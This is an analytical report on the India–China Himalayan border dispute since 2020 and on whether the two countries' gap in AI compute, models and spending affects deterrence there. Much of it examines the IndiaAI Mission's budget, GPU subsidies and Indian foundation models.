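# India–China AI competition and deterrence on the Himalayan border

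## The border dispute since 2020 and the ideas needed to judge it

India and China are nuclear-armed neighbours that have never agreed on where their Himalayan border runs. They fought a war over it in 1962, and in June 2020 their soldiers killed one another there for the first time in 45 years. China has one of the world's two largest artificial intelligence (AI) industries, while India's is far smaller and runs on imported chips. Armies use AI to sort satellite pictures, steer drones and speed up decisions, so this gap could in principle change what either army dares to do in the mountains. Judging whether it does requires understanding the dispute and what deterrence would mean there.

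### The line and the patrols

The Line of Actual Control (LAC) separates Indian-held territory from Chinese-held territory. No treaty defines it, and the two governments have never exchanged full maps of where each thinks it lies. Indian officials put its length at roughly 3,500 kilometres, the figure Pasricha (2026) uses in *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*, while Chinese officials have spoken of about 2,000.

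The largest claims are at the two ends of the border. In the west, China holds Aksai Chin, a high desert of about 38,000 square kilometres that India regards as part of its territory of Ladakh. China runs a road across it that connects Xinjiang and Tibet. In the east, China claims about 90,000 square kilometres, covering most of the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh, which it calls southern Tibet. India treats the McMahon Line as the boundary there. British and Tibetan negotiators drew the line in 1914, and China has never accepted it.

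Each army patrols up to where it believes the line runs. Where those beliefs differ, both armies patrol the same ground, and neither wants to stop because that would weaken its government's claim. Pema Khandu, the chief minister of Arunachal Pradesh, acknowledged in October 2026 that Indian soldiers go over to the Chinese side and that Chinese patrols sometimes cross to the Indian side (Sultan, 2026, *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs 'transgression, not intrusion'*). To keep such meetings from turning lethal, the two governments agreed in 1996 that neither army would open fire within two kilometres of the LAC.

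### Galwan and its aftermath

Indian and Chinese soldiers kept to that rule in part on the night of 15 June 2020, when they fought with stones, iron rods and clubs in the Galwan Valley in eastern Ladakh. At least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died, according to ABC News' *India's Modi and China's Xi seek to reset ties on BRICS sidelines* (2026). India announced its losses within a day, while China did not name its four dead until February 2021. Outside estimates of Chinese deaths are much higher, and Beijing has never accepted them.

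The governments blame each other for the clash. Two days later, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told his Chinese counterpart that Chinese troops had tried to build a structure on India's side of the LAC after commanders had agreed to pull back, and that the violence that followed was planned. China's foreign ministry said that the whole valley lay on China's side, that Indian troops had been building roads and bridges there since April, and that on the night of the clash they crossed the line and attacked Chinese soldiers who had come to negotiate. The accounts differ on who struck first and where the line ran, so even a complete record of the night would settle only part of the dispute.

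Both countries then sent tens of thousands of troops to the area. In late August 2020 Indian soldiers occupied heights south of Pangong Lake, which gave New Delhi something to trade in negotiations. Over the next two years the two armies pulled back from one standoff site after another. Lalwani (2026) counts five such sites in Ladakh in *The Evolving China-India Military Balance*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress. The withdrawals left buffer zones that neither army patrols, in territory India considers its own. These zones keep soldiers from clashing, but they also deny India the use of ground its soldiers had patrolled before 2020. That loss is relevant to whether pushing forward brings gains, a question this report takes up later.

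India announced an arrangement for the two remaining places, Depsang and Demchok, on 21 October 2024. The next day, as Global Times reported in *China, India reach resolutions on issues concerning the border area* (2024), China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two sides had reached "resolutions" but gave few other details. Troops pulled back, took down tents and sheds, and began to coordinate their patrols. Accounts differ on how much access India regained. The commentator Bhat (2026), in *Sino-Indian transactions of territory and trade*, writes that Indian soldiers can again reach patrolling points 10 to 13 in Depsang, which Chinese troops had blocked, and calls this a return to the position before 2020. Lalwani says only that India regained access to "at least some" patrolling points.

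Indian officials saw this as the first of three steps. The first, disengagement, moves soldiers a few kilometres back from the points where they face each other. The second, de-escalation, would move the forces behind them to agreed areas farther away. The third, de-induction, would send the reinforcements home. In February 2026 Lalwani found no progress on the second or third step, and put the number of extra Indian troops at "up to" 60,000 in one passage and "over" 60,000 in another, compared with perhaps 20,000 extra Chinese troops.

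In an annual report released on 14 September 2026, India's defence ministry said that China had significantly reduced its deployment during 2025, and Bhat writes that the cut in eastern Ladakh came to about half of the peak. This conflicts with Lalwani's account, but less than it first appears to, because the ministry still counted ten brigade-sized Chinese forces along the LAC and, on the natural reading of its sentence, ten more in training areas. A Chinese combined-arms brigade has roughly 5,000 soldiers at full strength, so the ten forces along the LAC could total around 50,000. China has probably withdrawn some soldiers. India has not announced a matching withdrawal, and Pasricha notes that the ministry gave no figure for India's own troops and described their deployment as "robust".

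### The thaw, and how far to trust it

Diplomatic relations improved faster than the military situation on the border. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Xi Jinping met in Kazan, Russia, on 23 October 2024. India's Ministry of External Affairs calls these their first full talks in nearly five years in its *India-China Bilateral Brief* (2026). When Modi went to Tianjin in August 2025, the two leaders agreed that their countries were development partners and not rivals, according to Dawn's *China, India had 'active' communication over border control*. Indian pilgrims also returned to Tibet that year, and direct flights resumed in October.

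On 25 August 2026, the officials who lead the boundary negotiations, Ajit Doval for India and Wang Yi for China, held their 25th round in Beijing. CPPR, an Indian think tank, notes in *The 8-point Joint Statement* that both governments issued the same text, which commits them to negotiate a framework for a settlement and to deal promptly with trouble at the border. The talks also produced an expert group on drawing the boundary and a working group on managing it, according to China Daily's *Actions key to China-India consensus* (2026). In 2025 the negotiators had agreed to look for an "early harvest", meaning they would settle the easier stretches of the boundary first, but The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that the new text left this out. Bhat, writing in October, still treats the idea as under consideration.

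Xi then came to New Delhi for the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, his first visit to India since 2019, and met Modi on 12 September 2026. *Xi's India return signals thaw in ties* (Raj, 2026) quotes the Indian summary of the meeting, which said the leaders welcomed "steady progress" and committed themselves to a fair and mutually acceptable settlement. Xi also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026) presents this proposal as a possible test of whether better political relations can produce practical cooperation. One of the Chinese scholars Deng interviewed doubted that they can, because mistrust remains.

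At the other end of the border, meanwhile, people in Arunachal Pradesh had been reporting Chinese troops and graffiti since July. Generals met there on 6 and 7 September, days before Xi arrived. In October the head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, which guards much of the line, spoke of a continuing face-off at several places in the state (MK, 2026, *ITBP Chief Confirms Ongoing China Face-Offs In Arunachal*). India's foreign ministry declined to give details but said that such disturbances happen when Chinese troops depart from "established patrolling patterns" (Jacob, 2026, *India says Chinese deviation from established patrolling patterns disturbs LAC situation*). Beijing answered that its patrols were routine and kept to the agreements (Free Press Journal, 2026, *China Responds To Reports Of India-China Border Face-Offs In Arunachal Pradesh*).

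Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026) reports that the corps commanders talked for nearly ten days in November, with an Indian diplomat in the room. The latest report, Bhattacharjya's *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (2026), cites a single unnamed source, who said on 22 November that "de-escalation was visible" on the ground. Indian troops were still there in strength.

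Officials on both sides describe these developments as stabilisation. In June 2026, a Chinese spokesman called the border "generally stable", according to Xinhua's *Communication channels on China-India border issues smooth* (2026). Doval went further in August and credited peace on the border for the return of normal relations, according to Hindustan Times' *India, China discuss peace along LAC, border delimitation* (2026).

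Madan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar who testified at the same hearing as Lalwani, calls it a "tactical thaw". Madan says India feared another escalation, needed time to build up its forces and partnerships, and did not know what the next American president would do about China. China faced slowing growth and American pressure, and wanted to keep India from moving closer to Washington. These reasons may not last. Lalwani thinks talk of rapprochement is overstated and adds that Chinese construction of airfields and other military sites near the border sped up after the 2024 arrangement, although a real thaw should have slowed it.

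All of these witnesses have something at stake. Governments in the middle of a reconciliation will call it solid, and Lalwani was arguing for closer defence ties between India and the United States, which is harder to do if the border is calming down. Lalwani and Madan also spoke in February, before the August text and the summit. Even so, the autumn's events in Arunachal Pradesh fit Madan's reading better. The face-offs went on for weeks after the leaders had shaken hands and, like those of 2020, arose because the two sides' patrols had different ideas of where the line runs. The officials can fairly point out that the commanders kept talking and that, as far as either government has disclosed, nobody died.

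### AI terms, deterrence terms and a test

An AI model is a program that has learned from data instead of following rules written by a person. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. People often count it in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability at a given date. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training, and run it on their own computers. An Indian company can therefore run a Chinese open-weight model without sending data to China, and the Chinese developer cannot switch it off.

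Deterrence means persuading an opponent that using force will bring more loss than gain. Deterrence by denial works by making an attack likely to fail. India keeps tens of thousands of soldiers in Ladakh through the winter mainly to block a Chinese advance. Deterrence by punishment threatens painful retaliation whether or not the attack succeeds, such as seizing ground elsewhere or, at the extreme, using nuclear weapons. A fait accompli is a way around both. One side quickly takes something, usually small, and leaves the other to accept the loss or start a bigger fight to undo it. Indian critics see the blocked patrolling points in Depsang roughly this way. Nuclear weapons are of limited use against a fait accompli because few people would believe a threat to use them over a patrolling point.

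A little algebra shows where a gap in AI could enter. Suppose a government values a piece of ground at V and thinks it has a probability p of taking and keeping it. Let C be the cost it expects from trying, including retaliation, and W what it expects to get by leaving things alone. Force is tempting when

pV − C > W.

Denial lowers p and punishment raises C. W matters because a government that expects to be much weaker in five years may think it has to act now. No cabinet puts real numbers on these quantities, but any claim that AI will make the border safer or more dangerous has to be about one of them.

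An AI gap is *stable* if it lowers the incentive to use force, *provocative* if it raises it, and *irrelevant* if it leaves it unchanged. For example, if better image analysis lets Chinese commanders see that an Indian convoy is carrying winter stores and not assault troops, they have less reason to strike first, and the gap is stable. If Chinese software can find and target Indian guns faster than Indian crews can move them, a quick seizure of territory looks more likely to work, and the gap is provocative. If a Chinese chatbot beats an Indian one at mathematics but this doesn't affect what either army can see, hit or hold, the gap is irrelevant to the border, even if it matters to the two economies.

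The answer can differ between the two armies. Faster Chinese targeting might tempt Chinese commanders to act aggressively, and it might also lead Indian commanders to fire early, before they lose their guns, or to give way. The test also has to cover fights that nobody ordered. If Galwan began as a brawl between patrols, as it may have, no calculation in either capital caused it, and better software would not have prevented it. Commanders start calculating in the hours afterwards, when they decide whether to send reinforcements, open fire or call the other side.

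## What the IndiaAI Mission has paid for and produced

India's main public effort to catch up in AI is the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 and set aside ₹10,371.92 crore for five years. A crore is ten million, so this was about $1.25 billion at the time. The programme is civilian. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister for electronics and information technology, told parliament in July 2026 that the Mission's application work favours healthcare, agriculture, governance, climate, cybersecurity and financial regulation; his list did not include defence. Any effect the Mission has on the border will be indirect, through the chips, models and engineers it leaves in the country.

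The money is divided among seven parts. The cabinet's announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, gives some of their purposes. The government gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, a breakdown of the sums in December 2024. The term "foundation model" in the second row means a general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular jobs.

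| Part of the Mission | What it is for | Allocation (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Subsidised GPU time | 4,563 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971 |
| Startup Financing | Investment in AI start-ups | 1,943 |
| FutureSkills | Courses, fellowships and training labs | 883 |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for public services | 689 |
| Datasets Platform | Shared non-personal data | 200 |
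| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety research and guidelines | 20 |

Compute takes 44% of the mission's budget and data 2%. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission*, a budget analysis from a Bengaluru think tank, finds that most spending so far has gone to compute subsidies and that the other parts have received little attention. Those parts have produced some results, on a small scale. By July 2026 the government had awarded 686 fellowships and opened 27 training labs, with 188 more on the way, and public bodies were using 20 AI tools from its hackathons, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The national AI safety institute was still being set up.

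### How the compute scheme works

The government rents nearly all of this computing power from private companies. Data-centre operators bid an hourly price for each type of GPU they offer, and officials call the lowest bid the L1 price. Successful bidders join an approved panel for 36 months, which both sides can agree to extend by 12, according to a press release from NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division. The companies then buy the chips, almost all of them foreign. By October 2026 the panel had 14 members, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), although ministers put the number at 15.

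Start-ups, small companies, universities, researchers and government bodies apply for GPU time through an online portal. Allocation depends on who the applicant is, how many hours they want and how much subsidy they need (Singh, 2026, *India's AI compute race*). Large requests go through an extra review, and committees choose which model builders to back.

The size of the subsidy depends on the work. Most users get up to 40% off compute for adapting an existing model or for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that companies training a foundation model from scratch get all of their compute free. At an L1 price of about ₹140 an hour per chip, renting eight Nvidia H100s, which are suited to training large models, would cost roughly ₹188,000 for one week. With the full 40% discount,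 a start-up would pay about ₹113,000 and the state would pay the rest, while a company chosen to build a foundation model would pay nothing.

Officials usually quote a price of ₹65 per GPU hour, an average across cheap and expensive chips after the subsidy. This is close to the average L1 price of nearly ₹115 minus the 40% subsidy.

The state has also ordered a large machine of its own for a government data centre in Delhi. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) puts its computing power at around 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations a second. If the ministry is counting at the precision normally used for training, the machine is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s, a small addition to the rented pool.

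### Chips onboarded, installed and used

The Mission's best-known figure is its 38,000 GPUs. Prasada gave parliament the exact number, 38,231, in March 2026. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* describes them as "onboarded" through the portal. An onboarded chip is one that a company has agreed to supply, and it may not yet be switched on or even in India.

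In 2025, when companies had promised about 34,000 GPUs, Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that about half that number were in place. When officials raised the delay, the companies replied that their agreements gave them until 7 August. Many more chips have probably been installed since, but the totals that ministers quote still count chips onboarded rather than installed.

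Use is lower still. The programme was founded on the argument that Indian developers could not get enough chips, but a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government will therefore probably encourage the companies to sell spare capacity worldwide at commercial prices until Indian demand grows.

The official figures for GPU hours are inconsistent, but all fall well short of what the chips could supply in a year. In July and August, ministers told parliament that they had sanctioned 93.18 lakh hours for 237 projects. A lakh is 100,000, so that is about 9.3 million hours, which the 38,000 onboarded chips could supply in ten days. Yet by October the free compute promised to model builders alone was worth about ₹1,058 crore, enough for around 76 million hours at the H100 price. Either the ministers' figure leaves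 out the model builders or someone wrote "lakh" instead of "million". The second explanation fits the subsidy data better. Even then, 93 million hours is little more than a quarter of what the chips could deliver in a year.

The people Singh interviewed gave several explanations for why cheap chips stand idle, mostly to do with the terms of access. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, said that leases for adapting models end after seven days, and that start-ups which have promised customers a fixed price cannot absorb a sudden rise in their computing costs. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the available GPUs are better suited to inference than to training frontier models, and pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an earlier public supercomputer. Kate also estimated that training still uses about 80% of the hours,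 while more than 60% of the start-ups now asking for access want to run models rather than train them.

### Money promised and money spent

The government has spent far less on the Mission than the headline outlay. It spent ₹19.24 crore in the financial year 2024–25, according to budget papers that Takshashila Institution analysed. It budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, later revised this down to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. If it spends the full ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore, the three-year total will be about ₹1,819 crore, or less than 18% of the outlay. Spending the rest over the following two years would take more than four times the 2026–27 budget each year.

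Some of this follows from the scheme's design, because a subsidy on GPU hours costs little when few people use them. For the same reason, subsidy figures need careful reading. The Takshashila Institution writes that over ₹1,100 crore of compute subsidy has been "disbursed", which is more than the entire Mission had to spend in its first two years. Most of that sum must be money the government has promised to pay as users draw on their allocations.

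The latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, could change the pace. This time the government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and hand it out as applications arrive. An official told Business Standard that the guarantee would help the companies attract investors. It also moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the state. At ₹115 an hour, 10,000 chips running continuously for five years would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half of the Mission's total outlay. The actual cost may be well below that, since long contracts are normally discounted and the official gave examples of L1 (lowest-bid) prices as low as ₹57. The purchase would run past 2029, when the Mission's five years end.

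By early December 2026, the government had not announced an approved second phase of the Mission or a budget for one. The cabinet did approve Semicon 2.0 in July 2026, but that is part of the separate semiconductor programme and funds chip design and manufacturing, not model training. Its budget is ₹1.27 lakh crore (₹127,000 crore), about twelve times the IndiaAI Mission's outlay, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). AI projects can also apply to a general research and innovation fund of ₹1 lakh crore over six years. The government has been slow to spend this money too. It budgeted ₹20,000 crore for the fund in 2025–26 but cut this to ₹3,000 crore during the year.

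### The models

The ministry has chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 of them large and eight small. The teams keep the intellectual property. By August 2026 several had launched products, including a speech-to-speech model from Gnani.ai and a video generator from Avataar AI, but the start-up Sarvam AI has received most of the attention.

Sarvam launched two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, during an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It also offers a chat app called Indus. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, writes that Sarvam trained its models from scratch in India and competes by fitting them to local languages and to the systems its customers already run. Competing this way is sensible for a company that cannot outspend the largest laboratories.

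India's position on general AI ability is weak. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counted 257 AI models on sale worldwide in August, two of them built in India, and judged the Indian entry both the weakest and the cheapest. American and Chinese models handle almost all of India's AI work.

Sarvam's next planned step is a model with a trillion parameters, nearly ten times the size of its largest so far. At the end of August 2026, the company planned to release it within six months, according to *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that has invested in Sarvam, expects the model to be globally competitive. The report notes that it would still be smaller than the top American and Chinese models, though a model's ability also depends on how much good data it is trained on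 and how well its developers train it.

BharatGen, a government-backed consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, started much smaller. Its first language model, Param-1, had about 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on English and Hindi text, Outlook Business reported in 2025. Its successor, Param2, followed in February 2026, with 17 billion parameters and coverage of 22 Indian languages. BharatGen builds its models for public services, where a farmer or a patient may need to ask a question aloud in a language that foreign developers have neglected.

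The newest release is Chariot-1, which the ministry launched on 26 November 2026. Its language model has about 11 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion of them for any piece of text, so it needs less computation than its full size suggests. A companion model turns text into speech in English and ten Indian languages. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes two of the techniques behind Chariot-1.

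The first, IndicShift, deals with tokens, the fragments into which a model breaks text before processing it. Software designed mainly around English tends to split Indian scripts into many small fragments, so the same sentence takes more computation to process in Tamil than in English. Many Indian scripts use different letters for the same sounds, and IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. It needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser. With the same amount of compute, it raised performance in Indian languages by 5% to 8% without reducing performance in English or computer code.

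The second technique, nested training, produces three sizes of the model in one run, for data centres, laptops and phones. The developers report that this is 62% faster than training the three separately. This is the Mission-funded work closest to something a soldier could use, since a model on a laptop needs no network and a mountain post may not have one. But the speech model does not support Chinese or Tibetan, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the developers had the army in mind.

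These efficiency gains are useful, but they do not put Chariot-1 near the frontier, and some of the early promises were much bigger. The ministry counts Chariot among the first four teams it selected. Those teams were Sarvam, Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan.AI, so Chariot is presumably Soket or Gan.AI under a new name. In 2025 Soket committed to building a model with 120 billion parameters, according to Analytics India Magazine's *With 34000 GPUs, IndiaAI Mission Backs Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan.AI*.

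The Takshashila Institution reads the Mission as an effort to spread AI into everyday services, with Indian models as the interface between citizens and the state. It also observes that the most advanced reasoning remains in American and Chinese systems. Matching the best laboratories was never quite the Mission's aim, so it would be unfair to judge it a failure for not doing so. For the border, the focus on everyday services matters more than the models' parameter counts, because a good Marathi voice assistant may improve a rural clinic but does not help locate a Chinese artillery battery.

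### The argument over national champions

The strongest evidence on who benefits comes from the news site ThePrint, which reviewed 304 approvals on the compute portal up to 8 October 2026. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* reports the results. Builders of foundation models held only 16 of the approvals but received ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore in committed subsidies, about 83%. Government departments and state-owned companies received 12.5%, and researchers, students and fellows received 0.8% (₹10.14 crore). The remainder, less than 4%, presumably went mainly to start-ups that build products on existing models.

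In March 2026 Prasada told parliament that of the 190 projects approved by then, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small companies, and 36 to academics, researchers and students. The last group had almost a fifth of the projects but has less than a hundredth of the money.

Part of that imbalance arises because training a large model takes thousands of GPUs for months and the state pays the whole bill, while a doctoral student may need one GPU for an afternoon and gets a 40% discount. But some researchers received a subsidy of ₹18, which covers less than an hour on a single GPU. It is hard to believe they could not have used more.

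Sridharan, a corporate adviser, and Venkatanarayanan, a security researcher, accept that supporting foundation models is a legitimate priority, but they object to committees giving most of a public resource to a few companies. They think an AI industry also needs firms that make chips, software libraries, datasets and security products, and that it needs many small experiments, most of which will fail. They ask why India does not have hundreds of start-ups checking whether AI services keep their customers' data safe, when demand for such checks is obvious.

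Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, takes the opposite view. He told Singh that India should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players", because the benefits of scale grow disproportionately in frontier models. He is right about training, because if the ministry divided 76 million GPU hours equally among 304 applicants, each would get about 250,000, far too few to train a competitive large model.

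In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the physicist and columnist Sahdev (2026) thinks both camps are arguing about the wrong resource. He writes that a government should pay for things that would not happen without it, and that computing gets cheaper every year whatever India does. A GPU bought today will be outdated within a few years, he argues, while good data in India's many languages would keep its value, and nobody else is going to assemble it. Subbarao made a similar point to Singh, saying that 50,000 H100s would not make up for a developer having too little text in Indian languages. Sahdev's case is weak on timing, because a country that waits for compute to become cheap will always be training the models that others trained several years earlier. His complaint about data is harder to answer, given the 2% that the Datasets Platform receives.

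Balaji's argument justifies giving the model builders a large share, but not giving researchers so little. Tripling the researchers' subsidy would cost about ₹20 crore, less than 2% of the builders' subsidy. No builder would have to give up chips, because there are spare ones for which officials are seeking foreign customers. The application process and the 60% of the cost that most users must pay themselves are the current limits, and the ministry could change both without buying more chips.

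Private investors, like the state, have backed Sarvam. The company raised $346 million of the $399 million that went to start-ups working on AI for Indian languages in 2026, according to data from the research firm Tracxn in Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). India has no other company of similar size to take Sarvam's place if it struggles.

That concentration became a political problem in November, when Sarvam announced a commercial service that also runs Chinese open-weight models, and critics asked what the public subsidy had been for. The government denied any misuse. It said it supported Sarvam to develop Indian models and that the company's commercial services are a separate matter, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sarvam added that it runs the service on GPUs it bought with private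 money. These statements answer the accusation of misuse but not the complaint about concentration. Ministers have mostly responded to that complaint in parliament by listing how many projects, labs and centres they have approved.

Sarvam is the mission's largest beneficiary. In return for subsidised compute, the government is set to take 1% to 2% of the company through instruments that convert into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. A funding round valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

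## The size of China's lead in compute, models and money

The IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, about $1.25 billion, would pay for about a fifth of one Chinese data centre. Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips, runs the centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and company records, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far. Horinger is small by American standards. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, has about 18 times its computing power, according to Epoch AI's list of the largest sites.

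India trails China and China trails the United States on nearly every measure, but the distances vary a good deal with what one counts.

### How China's AI industry works

Most of the money and chips in Chinese AI belong to large platform companies. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu grew rich on shopping, messaging, short videos and search, and they now build AI into products that hundreds of millions of people already use. Their AI earns little so far, so they cover the losses on their models with income from advertising and cloud rental. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms together make about 10% of the AI revenue of the American laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic.

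Smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI compete with the platforms mainly by giving models away. An open-weight release wins users quickly, and rivals can study and build on it, so good ideas soon spread between laboratories. Alibaba also releases its Qwen models this way. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* sets out to check this claim. If the claim is true, Meituan used more accelerators on one model than the IndiaAI Mission has onboarded for all its users.

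Provinces and cities compete to attract these firms with land, cheap electricity and investment from guidance funds, which mix state and private money. A national programme called East Data, West Computing steers new data centres inland, where power costs less. Horinger is in one of the programme's hubs. By 2023 China had 60 "intelligent computing" centres and 633 large conventional data centres, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

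Beijing also pushes the rest of the economy to use AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Factories are a natural place to start, since China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 against 34,200 in the United States, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index.

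### Counting the money

The AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China (The Next Web, 2026). Quartz notes the Index's warning that these figures understate China's spending because they exclude state funds. The Index's estimate for guidance funds is $912 billion, according to The Machine Herald, but that total covers 2000 to 2023 and many industries besides AI, so it is not comparable with one year's private AI investment.

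Private investment figures also leave out what big companies spend from their own earnings. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. That is nearly $18 billion a year from one company, more than the Index's figure for all of China. It is also about 70 times the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget, and the Mission has spent well below that.

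One government programme is a poor measure of all Indian spending, but Alibaba's pledge averages about $340 million a week, roughly what Sarvam raised in all of 2026.

### Models on the same tests

The AI Index counted 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones, twice China's total for the year before. Such counts include very few Indian models. Poleg, a writer on technology and economics, added up the estimated compute behind the models in Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

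In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points, according to Quartz's report on the Index, and the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. Earlier editions took this figure from a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Such votes reward pleasant answers to ordinary questions and are a weaker measure of performance on long, difficult work. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That lag is probably the more useful figure, though both predate the models either country released in the second half of 2026.

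The gap between China and India is much larger. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs the same tests on every model and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave Sarvam's larger model 18 points and the smaller one 12. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5 had scored 50 in February. Sarvam's previous model, adapted from a French one, scored only 8, so India is improving.

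The index's points are not proportional to ability, so GLM-5's score of 50 against Sarvam's 18 does not make it nearly three times as capable. A newer Chinese score would not update the comparison, because Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests and its current page on Sarvam shows no result for the 105-billion-parameter model. The AI researcher Raschka lists the new version's categories as knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks, so a model gets little credit for understanding spoken Marathi. Sarvam would do worse than the best Chinese models on most things an engineer or analyst wants, but the index does not show which would work better on a rural helpline.

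### Converting the Mission's chips

The Mission's 38,231 GPUs range from small chips for running models to some of Nvidia's most powerful, so the number says little until one converts it. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100, and multiplying by the number of chips. With *n* chips of type *i*, each running at speed *r*, the total is

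H100e = Σ nᵢ × (rᵢ / r_H100).

IndiaAI's table on the Mission's compute portal lists the chips each supplier has offered. The total of 45,081 is higher than the number ministers give, but the table shows the mix of chips on offer.

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 | 1 | 16,496 |
| Nvidia H200 | 7,916 | 1 | 7,916 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 2.5 | 20,480 |
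| Google Trillium | 5,548 | 0.93 | 5,160 |
| Nine other types | 6,929 | about 0.45 | 3,150 |
| Total | 45,081 | 1.18 | about 53,200 |

The H200 counts the same as the H100 because both do arithmetic at the same speed, though the H200 has more memory. The factor for the B200 comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and the others follow from the manufacturers' specifications.

At the average of 1.18 H100e per chip, the ministers' 38,231 chips come to about 45,000 H100e. The true figure depends on which 6,850 chips the ministers leave out. If those are all B200s, the total falls to 36,000 H100e, and if they are the weakest chips in the table, it is about 51,000.

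Yotta accounts for more than half of the converted total because it offered all the B200s. In mid-2025 it had installed only about half of its allocation and was waiting for the rest, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. The Mission's actual computing capacity therefore depends heavily on one company's deliveries.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up the chips Chinese companies get by every route and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 were bought legally from abroad, 452,000 were smuggled in, 904,000 were made in China and 1,026,000 were rented in foreign data centres. These figures mostly run to the end of 2025. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the computing power Chinese models need and reached nearly the same total.

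The rented chips are outside China, and the other three sources add up to about 1.8 million. Other evidence supports that figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out an official speech that gave China's AI computing power as 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If officials counted at 16-bit precision, as Chinese totals for AI usually do, that equals 1.6 million H100s.

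The two estimates agree partly by luck, because Epoch AI assumes more smuggling than ChinaTalk and fewer chips from legal and domestic sources. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It had no sales records from smugglers and had to guess what share of them the authorities catch, from 10% to 80%.

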